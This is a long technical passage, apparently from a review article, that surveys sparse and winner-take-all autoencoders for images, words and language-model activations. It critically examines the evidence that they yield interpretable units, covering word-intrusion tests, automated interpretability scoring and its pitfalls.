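The first step makes copying individual pixels ineffective. With 128 feature maps, at most 128 positions are active, so single-pixel filters could fill in at most 128 pixels of a 784-pixel handwritten digit. A better reconstruction requires each filter to produce a larger piece of the image, such as a stroke.

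Spatial selection alone still uses every filter for every image, so Makhzani and Frey added the second step. In a batch of 100 images, each feature map has 100 winners, and a rate of 5% keeps five. Each image then has an average of 6.4 active positions out of about 100,000.

A reviewer of "Winner-Take-All Autoencoders" asked why the model keeps only one activation per feature map. Makhzani and Frey replied that keeping more reduced the reconstruction error but increased the classification error, because the filters became less sharp. This is some evidence against choosing between sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error alone.

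The winner-take-all autoencoder drops both sparsity constraints after training. Makhzani and Frey then apply max-pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each small region of a feature map. For handwritten digits, the single-layer version with 128 maps produces 12,800 numbers per image. Some of these may be zero, but the representation can be far denser than the codes used to train the decoder.

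### Competitive learning and k-means

Training by competition is older than these autoencoders. In competitive learning, as Chen and Zaki (2017) describe it in *KATE*, units compete for the right to respond to part of the data, which makes each unit more specialized. In its simplest form, the unit that best matches an input moves its weights towards that input, and the other units don't change.

The k-means clustering algorithm works in much the same way. It assigns each data point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats. (Here k is the number of centres, not the number of winners.) The squared distance between a point x and a centre d is

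‖x − d‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖d‖² − 2x·d

If all the centres have the same length, the one nearest to x has the largest inner product with x. An autoencoder with tied weights, one winner per input and the winner's activation fixed at 1 therefore makes the same assignments as k-means with centres of equal length. It also shares the weakness that a centre that is not the nearest to any point never moves.

In a winner-take-all autoencoder, inputs compete for each unit, whereas in a k-sparse autoencoder the units compete for each input. This makes the k-sparse autoencoder the more direct descendant of competitive learning. The names can be confusing, because *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad, 2021) uses "k-winner-take-all" for the TopK rule, which keeps the k most active units for each input.

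### KATE: passing activation from losers to winners

Chen and Zaki's KATE (k-competitive autoencoder for text) also has units compete for each input. Its inputs are documents, represented as log-scaled word counts. The units use the tanh function, so their activations lie between −1 and 1. About half of the k winners are the units with the largest positive activations, and the rest are those with the most negative activations.

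KATE sets the losers to zero, but first adds up their activations, multiplies the sum by a constant α and adds the result to every winner of the same sign. Suppose six units have activations of 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.6, and k = 2. The winners become

0.8 + α(0.2 + 0.1) = 0.8 + 0.3α

−0.6 − α(0.1 + 0.3) = −0.6 − 0.4α

With α = 6.26, the value Chen and Zaki used in their experiments, these are about 2.68 and −3.10, and most of each winner's final activation comes from the losers.

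This gives losing units a gradient, because changing a loser's weights changes the winners' activations. Chen and Zaki argue that KATE therefore avoids the dead units of k-sparse autoencoders. However, a loser's own dictionary vector isn't part of the reconstruction, so the gradient adjusts how much the loser adds to the winners and doesn't directly train it to represent something they miss.

The transfer seems to make units more distinct. In a test with 20 units on newsgroup posts, the typical cosine similarity between two units' weight vectors fell from 0.154 without the transfer to 0.097 with it.

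KATE's units do not compete after training. A tanh unit is zero only if its weighted input is zero, so practically every unit is active for every document. Chen and Zaki consider this an advantage, since the units have already learned to be distinct. They also report that k-sparse autoencoders did better without selection at test time in all their experiments. Classifiers apparently benefit from information that selection discards, so good classification with these codes is weak evidence that a *sparse* code is useful, let alone interpretable.

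### Feature choice: different quotas for different units

In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) applied per-unit selection to activations from GPT-2 Small. The idea came from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialized subnetworks. Some of these models select experts for each token, while others select tokens for each expert. Like the latter, a feature-choice autoencoder selects, for each unit, the tokens in the batch that activate it most.

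The winner-take-all rule gives every unit the same quota of activations per batch. Equal quotas work poorly when some features are much more common than others. Suppose each unit keeps five activations from a batch of 100. If a feature occurs in one input in a thousand, about nine batches in ten don't contain it, but its unit may still have to learn from five inputs in each of those batches. If a feature occurs in 30 inputs per batch, one unit can cover only five of them, which favors splitting the feature among several units during training.

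Ayonrinde therefore also tried unequal quotas. In existing autoencoders, the frequency of a unit roughly follows a Zipf distribution, as word frequencies do, so the quota of the unit with frequency rank i is proportional to

1 / (i + β)^α

For GPT-2 Small, the Zipf formula has α of about 1 and β of about 6.8. With 24,576 units, batches of 1,536 tokens and an average activation rate of 0.8%, equal quotas would give each unit about 12 tokens. The Zipf formula gives the unit ranked 100th about 350 tokens and the lowest-ranked unit only one.

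Zipf quotas scored more than 10% higher than equal quotas on a measure of how much of the language model's performance survives when reconstructions replace its activations. Ayonrinde takes this as further evidence that some features are themselves more common than others. That is plausible, but the training procedure may exaggerate the advantage of Zipf quotas. Training began with a rule much like BatchTopK and switched to feature choice only for fine-tuning, when the units probably already had unequal frequencies.

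Ayonrinde also reports no dead units, even for autoencoders with 16 million and 34 million units. This result can't be attributed to feature choice alone, because the first phase of training used auxiliary losses to revive dead and rarely active units. The experimental setup describes autoencoders of at most 24,576 units, so it is also unclear how Ayonrinde obtained the figures for the largest sizes. As with the original winner-take-all rule, batches must be large enough for each unit to have something to respond to.

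### Does lifetime selection make units more interpretable?

Direct tests of this are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Ayonrinde mentions an automated interpretability evaluation but gives no scores. The closest recent work uses other methods to control how often units are active.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* adjusts each unit's offset during training. The algorithm lowers the offset if the unit is active more often than its target and raises it if the unit is almost never active. The units form ten groups, with targets from 10% to 0.1% of tokens. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method reconstructed about as well as TopK and consistently better than a version with one target for all units, which again suggests that equal quotas are a mistake. The main experiments measure reconstruction and agreement between training runs, but not interpretability.

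In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured interpretability in autoencoders that use a penalty, instead of winner-take-all selection, to limit how often each unit is active. They trained JumpReLU autoencoders with about 131,000 units on Gemma 2 9B and added a penalty on the square of each unit's frequency to the usual L0 penalty. This nearly eliminated units active on more than about 10% of tokens and made reconstruction slightly worse.

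The average automated interpretability score showed no clear pattern. When units were weighted by how often they were active, the new penalty had a neutral to positive effect on the score. The weighting makes sense because someone reading the code of a typical token will mostly see the units that are often active.

Smith and colleagues also worry that the penalty just splits a frequent unit into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. Their concern is reasonable because such a split can lower the penalty. Suppose a unit active on a fraction f of tokens adds f + f²/0.1 to the penalty. One unit active on half of the tokens adds 3, while five units each active on a different tenth add only 1 in total. An L0 penalty alone would be 0.5 in both cases.

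Some frequent units may also be worth keeping. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* finds that most units active on over 10% of tokens come in pairs that point in opposite directions and are never active together. The units change with the random starting weights, but the space they span stays much the same, which suggests the units reflect something real in the language model. A strict limit on each unit's frequency would force an autoencoder to break up such directions or leave them out.

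## What do units learned from images and words respond to?

The early papers on k-sparse and winner-take-all autoencoders were mostly about images, where readers can look directly at each unit's dictionary vector, or filter. Makhzani and Frey printed the filters and measured how well a simple classifier could use the activations. They did not test interpretability with people in either paper, for example by asking someone to describe a unit or predict when it would be active. Tests with human judges came from research on word vectors.

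### Strokes and whole digits

Makhzani and Frey trained k-sparse autoencoders with 1,000 units on the MNIST handwritten digits. At k = 100, the filters were small local fragments. At k = 40 they were longer pen strokes, and at k = 10 they were whole-digit shapes that no longer split the input into parts. This makes sense because each unit has to account for more of the image when fewer units may be active. *Interpretability as Compression* later found much the same progression.

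A logistic regression classifier trained on the fixed features had an error of 1.54% at k = 40, 1.35% at k = 25 and 2.10% at k = 10. The same kind of classifier had an error of 7.20% on raw pixels and 1.95% on features from a denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct clean images from corrupted ones. The test set has 10,000 images, so the difference between k = 40 and k = 25 is 19 images and could be chance. The rise from k = 25 to k = 10 is 75 images, which is probably too many to be chance. Errors on photographs of toys followed a similar pattern, with 10.4% at k = 200, 8.6% at k = 150 and 9.5% at k = 75.

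As Makhzani and Frey lowered the share of inputs for which each unit in the winner-take-all autoencoder could be active, its filters also changed from local fragments to longer strokes, and then to shapes that were too global. With 2,000 units, each active for 5% of the images in a batch, the classification error on MNIST was 1.20%.

The filters learned from photographs of faces showed mouths, noses, glasses and the borders of faces. The convolutional version, trained on patches of ordinary photographs, learned detectors for corners, circles and blobs.

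The setting with the lowest classification error does not necessarily have the most meaningful units. Makhzani and Frey explain that very local features classify poorly because a linear classifier can't combine them well enough. That is a limitation of the classifier, and a short fragment of a line may be as easy to describe as a long one. The whole-digit filters at k = 10 might be the easiest of all to name ("a slanted 7"), yet they gave the highest error of the three settings.

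The filters are also imperfect evidence of what the units respond to. The k-sparse autoencoder uses the same weights to encode and decode, so a filter shows what tends to activate its unit, apart from the effects of competition. But the encoder of the convolutional winner-take-all autoencoder has several layers and its own weights, so an image that strongly activates a unit may not look like the unit's filter.

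### Part-units and categorical-units

None of these autoencoders used labels in training. Rolfe and LeCun (2013), in *Discriminative Recurrent Sparse Auto-Encoders*, studied how adding labels affects a sparse autoencoder's units. Their network had 400 units and an L1 penalty, and its encoder computed the code in 11 rounds, with units exciting or inhibiting each other between rounds. They first trained the network only to reconstruct MNIST digits from a sparse code. Then they added a loss for predicting the digit's label, while keeping the original loss.

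Before the second phase, every unit represented a local pen stroke or something similar. Afterwards, most units still did, and Rolfe and LeCun call these "part-units", but a small number had become "categorical-units". The dictionary vector of a typical categorical-unit looks like a sharp example of a whole digit, although a few represent changes to a digit, such as a rotation.

Part-units usually become active in the first round, in direct response to the image. Categorical-units get more of their input from other units, so they often become active only in the second round, and their activity grows as compatible part-units support them. Categorical-units mostly inhibit one another, so one interpretation of the image tends to dominate.

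Rolfe and LeCun distinguished part-units from categorical-units by the angle between a unit's encoder weights and its dictionary vector. They counted units with an angle below 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) as part-units and those with an angle above 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) as categorical-units. They describe these cutoffs as heuristic, since the units form a continuum.

Both phases used the sparsity penalty, so the labels produced the units selective for a class. The sparse code alone gave sensible parts that were not specific to any digit. In one reconstruction of a 6, the first seven strokes could also have been the start of a 5.

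At k = 10, the k-sparse autoencoder learned whole-digit units and had to reconstruct each image from a handful of these global shapes alone, and classification got worse. Rolfe and LeCun's network also learned whole-digit units, but its part-units accounted for the differences between the prototype and the actual image. Its classification error was 1.08%.

### A unit that responds to faces

A much larger network learned, without labels, a unit that responds selectively to one class of images. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, which took three days on 1,000 machines. They then looked for units whose responses distinguished faces from other images.

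Le and colleagues call the network a sparse autoencoder, but it was sparse in a different sense from the autoencoders in the previous sections. It had three stages, each with a layer of linear filters, a pooling layer and a layer that normalized local contrast. A pooling unit combines a small neighbourhood of filters by taking the square root of the sum of their squared outputs. For each stage, the loss was

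‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + sum of squared filter outputs in pool j)

with λ = 0.1 and ε a small constant. The first term is the reconstruction error. Since the square root is essentially the pooling unit's own output, the second term is an L1 penalty on the pooling units.

This penalty favors few active pools but doesn't limit the number of active filters within a pool. Suppose two filters in the same pool have outputs of 3 and 4. The penalty is 5, the same as for outputs of 5 and 0. If the filters were in separate pools, the penalties would be 7 and 5, respectively. The network doesn't select the k largest activations or set weak ones to zero. The decoder uses the filter outputs rather than the pool outputs, so a pooling unit has no dictionary vector of its own.

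The test set had 37,000 images, including 13,026 faces. For each unit, Le and colleagues tried 20 thresholds and recorded the best accuracy at separating the faces from the other images. The table shows the best unit and its controls.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network before training | 67.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% |
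| Best unit after training without faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters taken from the training images | 74.0% |
| Best unit without contrast normalization | 78.5% |
| Best unit in the full network | 81.7% |

Choosing the best unit and threshold on the test images inflates the accuracy, but the untrained network had as many units to choose from and reached only 67.0%, so this can't explain much of the result. Le and colleagues also used a face detector to remove training images that contained faces, then trained the network again. The best unit then did no better than a good linear filter, so the selectivity came from the faces in the training data, even though they made up less than 3% of the patches sampled from it.

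The network also had units for cat faces and human bodies, with accuracies of about 75% and 77% on test sets where guessing again gives 64.8%. A numerical search for the input that would most activate the face unit produced an image that looked like a face.

With an accuracy of 81.7%, the best unit is still far from a clean face detector. It is wrong for 18.3% of the images, about half the 35.2% error rate of always answering "no face". The experiment also provides little evidence about typical units, because its results cover only the best unit for each of three concepts.

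Le and colleagues' result shows that selective units can arise without labels, but not that sparsity is the reason, because they don't report a version with the sparsity penalty removed. They did train more conventional deep autoencoders, whose best units reached 72.3% with three layers and 70.9% with six, but these differed in more than the penalty.

### SPINE and the word-intrusion test

Units learned from word vectors are easier to test with people, because one can list the words that activate each unit most. Two widely used sets of word vectors, GloVe and word2vec, give each word 300 numbers, learned from the words that occur near it in large collections of text. The individual numbers usually mean nothing to a reader. For instance, one of the GloVe numbers is high for "mathematics", "robes", "tito" and "aviation".

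Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, trained an autoencoder with 1,000 units on the vectors of 15,000 frequent words. They added noise to the inputs during training and limited every activation to between 0 and 1. The loss has three terms:

- **Reconstruction loss:** the squared error between the original word vector and the reconstruction.
- **Average sparsity loss:** if a unit's average activation over all the words is above 0.15, the square of the excess.
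- **Partial sparsity loss:** a(1 − a) for every activation a, summed over the units and averaged over the words.

The third term addresses the problem with averages described earlier. A unit at 0.5 for every word adds 0.25 to the loss for each word, while a unit at 1 for half of the words and 0 for the rest adds nothing. Near zero, a(1 − a) has a slope of about 1, so it works much like an L1 penalty and pushes weak activations to exactly zero. Above 0.5 the slope is negative, so the term pushes activations towards 1. Adding it made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec at a similar reconstruction error.

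Subramanian and colleagues call SPINE a k-sparse autoencoder, but it penalizes average activations instead of selecting the k largest, so the number of active units can vary from word to word. If every activation were 0 or 1 and every unit were at its target, a word would have 150 active units on average, and each unit would be active for 2,250 of the 15,000 words, or 15%. The actual codes seem to be close to this. *Interpretable Neural Embeddings with Sparse Self-Representation* (2023) lists SPINE's codes as 85% zeros.

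To test the units, they used word intrusion, a method other researchers had developed for topic models. A judge sees the four words that activate a unit most, mixed with one intruder, and has to pick the word that doesn't belong. The intruder ranks in the bottom half of words for that unit but in the top 10% for another unit. For example, a judge might see "villages", "hamlet", "keyboard", "villagers" and "village". If the unit's top words have nothing in common, the judge can only guess, and will be right about 20% of the time.

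Subramanian and colleagues compared SPINE with the original vectors and with a sparse coding method that uses an L1 penalty and no encoder. They tested 300 dimensions of each, and three paid online judges answered each question, for a total of 5,400 answers. The researchers used the majority answer, or picked one at random if all three judges differed.

| | Dimensions | Correct, from GloVe | Correct, from word2vec | All three judges agreed (GloVe, word2vec) |
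|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 300 | 23% | 26% | 22%, 18% |
| Sparse coding | 1,000 | 28% | 42% | 21%, 28% |
| SPINE | 1,000 | 68% | 75% | 47%, 48% |

The original vectors score close to chance, and SPINE scores far above it. For GloVe, the gain from sparse coding could be sampling error, but SPINE's gain is too large for that.

Agreement between judges is a useful check, but it doesn't by itself make a unit interpretable. At least two of the three judges agreed on 83% of the SPINE questions for GloVe and 91% for word2vec, but three people guessing independently among five words would do so 52% of the time. For the original GloVe vectors, at least two judges agreed on 76% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 23% of the questions. Judges evidently often agreed on a word that stood out for some reason unrelated to the dimension.

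The test also covers only a unit's top four words, whereas a SPINE unit may be active for about 2,000. The intruder comes from the bottom half of the ranking, so judges don't have to distinguish words that activate the unit from words that nearly do. A unit whose top four words are all about villages could pass even if the other words that activate it were a mixture of topics. Word intrusion is therefore a weaker test than checking whether a description predicts when a unit is active.

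### Topics in documents

Chen and Zaki obtained similar word lists from whole documents with KATE, an autoencoder in which winning units absorb the activations of losing ones. They trained it on posts from 20 online newsgroups, using the 2,000 most frequent word stems. Each autoencoder had 20 units, and for each unit they listed the ten stems with the strongest connections to it.

In an ordinary autoencoder, all 20 units had "line", "subject" and "organ" as their three strongest stems. These presumably come from the header of each post, which gives its number of lines, its subject and the sender's organization. A k-sparse autoencoder with k = 6 reduced this overlap, but six of its units still had "line", "subject", "organ" and "white" as their top four stems. KATE's units had distinct lists. One list began with "god", "christian", "jesu" and "moral", although it also included "rutger" and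 "apr", which look like leftovers from addresses and dates.

The weight vectors of KATE's units were also more distinct, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.097, compared with 0.976 for the ordinary autoencoder, 0.268 for the k-sparse one and 0.249 for LDA, a standard statistical method for finding topics. But distinct units aren't necessarily interpretable, since random vectors would also be distinct. Chen and Zaki judged the word lists by eye and did not test them with people.

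They also compared how accurately a classifier could assign posts to newsgroups using each code. With 128 units, the accuracy was 8.4% for the ordinary autoencoder, 48.6% for the k-sparse one and 74.4% for KATE. A variational autoencoder, which has no sparsity constraint, reached 72.4%, so a code doesn't have to be sparse to do well on this task. Some of KATE's advantage came from seemingly minor choices. Replacing its tanh units with sigmoid ones lowered the accuracy to 56.8%, while turning off the amplification of the winners lowered it only to 71.1%.

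### How much of this is due to sparsity?

SPINE's scores are the best evidence from human raters in this group, but its codes differ from the original vectors in several ways. They are sparse, they have no negative values, and they have 1,000 dimensions instead of 300. *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding* (Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot, 2024) lists high dimensionality, sparsity and non-negativity as common to most interpretable word vectors. If these three properties nearly always occur together, comparing such methods with dense vectors can't show which one matters for interpretability.

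Having more units could plausibly help on its own, because fewer unrelated meanings have to share a unit. So could non-negativity, because each unit can only add to the reconstruction, and units can't cancel each other out as they could with negative values. Non-negativity also fits how people describe things. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a description of Pittsburgh might mention its bridges but wouldn't mention that it lacks the Statue of Liberty.

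The sparse coding baseline also had 1,000 dimensions and a sparsity penalty, and Subramanian and colleagues describe it as non-negative. It still scored only 28% and 42%, so these properties together don't guarantee units that people find coherent.

The comparison wasn't quite even. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to maximize an automatic topic-coherence score, subject to a cap on reconstruction error. That score is known to correlate with human judgments, so they were selecting for something close to what the intrusion test measures. For the baseline, they used the recommended settings, which were tuned on word similarity. Some of SPINE's lead may come from the tuning rather than the method.

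The baseline had done better in its own evaluation. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) gave word-intrusion questions to three judges and concluded that the sparse vectors were more interpretable than the dense ones. Average agreement between judges was 57% for the dense vectors and 71% for the sparse ones. But agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, given how often judges in the SPINE test agreed on wrong answers.

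In one of two side experiments that changed fewer things, Subramanian and colleagues replaced both sparsity terms with an L1 penalty. At a given reconstruction error, the L1 version had lower automatic coherence scores, so the kind of sparsity seems to matter. They suggest this is because their original loss pushes activations towards 1 as well as towards 0.

In the other, they changed the number of units. Coherence and interpretability got worse with 500 units and better with 2,000 or more, though the larger codes did much worse as inputs to other language tasks. At the extreme, a code with one unit per word would be perfectly interpretable but as uninformative as the dictionary that copies its training inputs. So the number of units itself affects interpretability, and a higher interpretability score doesn't always mean a better code.

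KATE's word lists look coherent even though its activations can be negative, which is weak evidence that non-negativity isn't essential. Its codes are also dense after training. If competition during training is enough to make units distinct, the sparsity of the final code may matter less than the training process.

A cleaner test of sparsity would compare autoencoders with the same number of non-negative units, all tuned for coherence, with and without the sparsity terms. Subramanian and colleagues report no human scores for such a comparison. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) probably comes closest, comparing sparse sentence codes with codes from a dense autoencoder. The sparse codes were much more interpretable, with a moderate loss of quality. However, the paper used its own new automatic measure of interpretability, and the only check on that measure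 was that it matched the researchers' own judgment.

### Larger vocabularies and shorter codes

The most direct follow-up to SPINE had less impressive results. In *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022) trained SPINE on French news with a vocabulary of 323,000 words instead of 15,000. Nineteen master's students in language processing answered the intrusion questions, three or four students per question. They found the intruder without hesitation in only 36% of the answers. The figure was 56% when it included answers in which they hesitated between the intruder and another word. In 19% of the answers, they saw no connection between any of the words.

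Prouteau and colleagues attribute the drop from 75% mainly to the vocabulary, since rare words are harder to group and earlier tests had kept only frequent ones. That is likely to be part of the explanation, but the tests differed in other ways:

- The French figures count individual answers, and Subramanian and colleagues counted majority votes. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are spread evenly, the majority rule gives 72%.
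- The students could say that they were unsure, and the 36% excludes those answers.
- The French text had been reduced to dictionary forms, so a unit's top words couldn't be "village" and "villages". Several of SPINE's English units have top words like these, which make the intruder easy to find.

Each question in the French test had only four words, which should have made guessing easier. Agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26 for SPINE, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

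The same students also judged a method called SINr, which isn't an autoencoder. It builds a network of words that occur together, finds communities of closely connected words and describes each word by its links to each community. For the version with 4,708 communities, the students found 35% of intruders without hesitation and 60% including hesitations, about the same as for SPINE. This version also needed far less computation than SPINE. Its vectors are also sparse and non-negative, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity either, but it shows that a method can produce units of this quality without training an autoencoder.

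*Word Equations* (2020) tries to name the units in advance by describing each word as a sparse combination of other words, so every dimension has a word as its label. When judges saw the label as a hint, they found the intruder significantly more often than with an ordinary sparse coding baseline. This is closer to testing a description than plain word intrusion is, but the hint also makes the question easier, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean that the dimensions themselves were more coherent.

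Some later comparisons don't use human judges. *Interpretable Neural Embeddings with Sparse Self-Representation* compares the average distance between a unit's top words and the intruder with the average distance among the top words. SPINE's ratios were 1.25 and 1.28, so the intruder was only about a quarter further from the top words than they were from each other. It's hard to say how a difference of that size would affect a person's judgment.

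A word with 150 active units would be hard to interpret even if every unit were coherent. In *Sparser is better*, Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023) distinguish the interpretability of a dimension from that of a whole word vector. They suggest aiming for about ten active units per word, citing psychological studies of how many properties people list or remember. SPINE's sparsity setting did little to help reach this goal because it barely changed how sparse the codes were.

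Guillot and colleagues therefore kept only the largest activations of each trained word vector and set the rest to zero, much like the selection step of a k-sparse autoencoder but without further training. They measured how well similarities between the shortened vectors matched human ratings of word similarity. SPINE's vectors did about as well with 50 active units per word as they had before shortening. With ten, the match was clearly worse, but the vectors kept much of the information. The original word2vec vectors also did about as well with their 50 largest entries as with all 300, so a code can be cut to 50 entries with little loss even if it wasn't trained to be sparse.

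## How interpretable are sparse codes of neural network activations?

To judge a unit trained on a language model's activations, researchers look for a description that fits the places in a large body of text where the unit is active. A list of words is not enough, because the activations at each token also depend on the text before it.

### Three ways to judge a unit

The simplest way to interpret a unit is to read passages in which it is active. Reading only those with the strongest activations is risky. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples, but weaker activations show them to be mixtures. A fairer sample includes passages from the whole range of activations, or passages chosen at random.

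Reading doesn't scale to thousands of units, so most studies use a language model as the reader. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023):

1. Collect passages in which the unit is active, with its activation at every token.
2. Show some of them to a language model and ask for a short description of what activates the unit.
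3. Give a language model only the description and have it predict the unit's activation at every token of other passages.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the automated interpretability score.

Newer versions replace the third step with yes-or-no questions that take less compute. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), the language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote each description from 40 passages, four from each of ten levels of activation. It then judged whether new passages would activate the unit ("detection") and whether tokens marked in new passages fitted the description ("fuzzing").

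*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) omits the description and gives a language model the intruder test, using five passages instead of words. This distinguishes an uninterpretable feature from a bad description, either of which can cause a low score in the standard procedure.

A one-unit probe starts from a known concept, such as French text. For each unit i, one fits a logistic regression with the unit's value zᵢ as its only input:

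probability that the concept is present = σ(wzᵢ + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and w and b are numbers fitted to labeled examples. If the autoencoder has a unit for French, that unit's probe will have a low error. Gao and colleagues fit a probe for every unit and keep the lowest error. They use the unit's value before the k largest are selected, so a unit can score well without being part of the sparse code.

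### Descriptions that are too broad

A description can cover everything that activates a unit and still be wrong most of the time. Gao and colleagues cite an example from Bills and colleagues in which a unit was active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a description that predicted activity on every "stop" got a high score.

Recall is the share of a unit's activations that a description predicts, and precision is the share of the description's predictions that are right. Suppose a unit activates on "stop" only when it completes "don't stop" or "can't stop", which is a tenth of the word's occurrences. The description "the word *stop*" then has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1.

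A typical test would miss this. Suppose the test uses 50 passages that activate the unit and 50 random passages of 32 tokens each. The random passages have 1,600 tokens, so on average they contain only 0.14 cases of "stop" that don't activate the unit. A scorer will therefore usually get all 100 passages right with either the broad description or the correct one. The rarer and more specific the unit, the less likely random passages are to expose an error, which is why Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as autoencoders grow.

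The remedy is to include near misses, such as passages with "stop" but without "don't", or to test on far more text. Testing on more text was expensive with the original procedure. Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 units on one 4,096-token passage would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

The problem persists in newer work. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) shows a unit that has a perfect score and a description beginning "The verb 'search' or its variants". One of the passages printed in the paper contains a "Search" that doesn't activate the unit.

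Scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing autoencoder units. Its passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of those that activate the unit, the strongest activation is on the ninth token. Chen tried a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Over 500 units of GPT-2 Small, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring. (Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code. With random marks on the inactive passages, the rule would score 0.880.)

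The language models don't seem to have used this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also tested one scorer on passages cut at random points, where a token's position gives no clue to the answer. Its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the right descriptions and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. So the descriptions carry information, but a score of 0.8 or 0.9 on a stored test means little unless we know what a rule that ignores the description would score.

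### The first comparisons with neurons

In 2023, two groups compared autoencoder units with a language model's neurons. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a model with a single layer of 512 neurons and trained an L1-penalized autoencoder with 4,096 units on their activations. One of the researchers then rated 412 samples from 162 units and neurons, without knowing which were which. Each sample covered a narrow range of activation strengths. The rating reflected how confident he was in a description, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the sampled passages and the unit's effect on the model's next-token predictions.

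Ratings above 8 meant roughly "quite interpretable". The median rating was 12 for sparse-code units and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

Automated tests gave similar results. In one, the language model Claude used a unit's description to guess which tokens the unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for autoencoder units and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. This test is valuable because the autoencoder is not trained on the studied model's predictions, so a unit's effect on them need not match the inputs that activate it.

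Some units had no counterpart among the neurons. For example, one was active mostly on Hebrew text, but a search found no neurons with Hebrew among their top examples.

The gap between 12 and 0 is too large to dismiss, but the study used a very small language model and only one rater, who was also an author. It left out 460 units that were never or almost never active, about 11% of the total. Weak activations fitted the descriptions less well than strong ones. There were also eight units for every neuron, and SPINE's results suggest that this alone could have raised the ratings.

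Cunningham and colleagues studied the residual stream of Pythia-70M, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. They scored the interpretability of 150 autoencoder units and of 150 directions from each of four other sources: the vector's own coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis, and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions whose values are statistically independent. The autoencoder's units scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they were comparable to ICA, and in the last layer they scored hardly any better than the alternatives.

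Cunningham and colleagues suggest that units in late layers may be easier to describe by what they do to the output than by what activates them. One of their examples is a unit that is active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowers the predicted probability that "s" comes next. The unit is inactive on some apostrophes, such as those in "I'll" and "don't", which other units cover, so "apostrophes" would be another description with good recall but poor precision.

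They also ran a test that isolates the effect of sparsity better than the comparisons with neurons do. The model had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is the other person mentioned earlier. They changed a name in the sentence, copied the activations of selected units from the changed version into the original, and measured how many units they had to copy before the model's predictions changed to match. They had to copy fewer units with the sparse dictionary than with principal component analysis or an autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty. Sparsity evidently concentrates the information for this task in fewer units, although that doesn't make each unit easy to describe.

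### Sixteen million units

Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-unit autoencoder for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. To measure precision as well as recall, they replaced English descriptions with patterns that a program can check. For each of up to 16 activating passages, the program finds the shortest ending that still activates the unit. It then replaces tokens one at a time with padding to see which ones matter. For the "don't stop" unit, the pattern would have to include what comes before "stop", because "stop" alone would not be enough to activate it.

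On GPT-2 Small, patterns for k-sparse units had more than 1.5 times the recall of patterns for ReLU units, and slightly lower precision (over 0.9 times as high). The autoencoders had the same number of units and a similar L0. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to the many weak activations of a ReLU unit that don't fit its main pattern. Selecting the k largest activations sets most of these to zero. If so, part of the gain comes from cutting off each unit's weakest activations rather than from better dictionary vectors.

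Gao and colleagues ran one-unit probes for 61 classification tasks, such as recognizing a text's sentiment or language. The k-sparse units generally did better than ReLU units, and both did much better than single coordinates of the residual stream. They call this measure noisy, and it relies on the assumption that the 61 concepts are ones a model should have units for.

A third test switched off one unit at a time and measured how many of the model's next-token predictions changed. The measure was the squared ratio of the L1 norm of the changes to their L2 norm, which equals m if m predictions change by the same amount and the rest don't change. It was between 10% and 14% of all the predictions counted for autoencoder units, and about 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream.

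Larger dictionaries generally did better on every test, but raising k had mixed effects:

| Test | Effect of raising k |
|---|---|
| Token patterns | Harder to find accurate ones |
| One-unit probes | Better, then worse |
| Effects of removing a unit | More concentrated, then less |

The reversals appear at k = 512. GPT-2 Small's activations have only 768 dimensions, so a code with 512 active units is no longer usefully sparse, and many of its units are active on a large share of tokens. With small dictionaries, such units are easy to describe by token patterns, because a pattern that matches almost every token is rarely wrong about when the unit is active.

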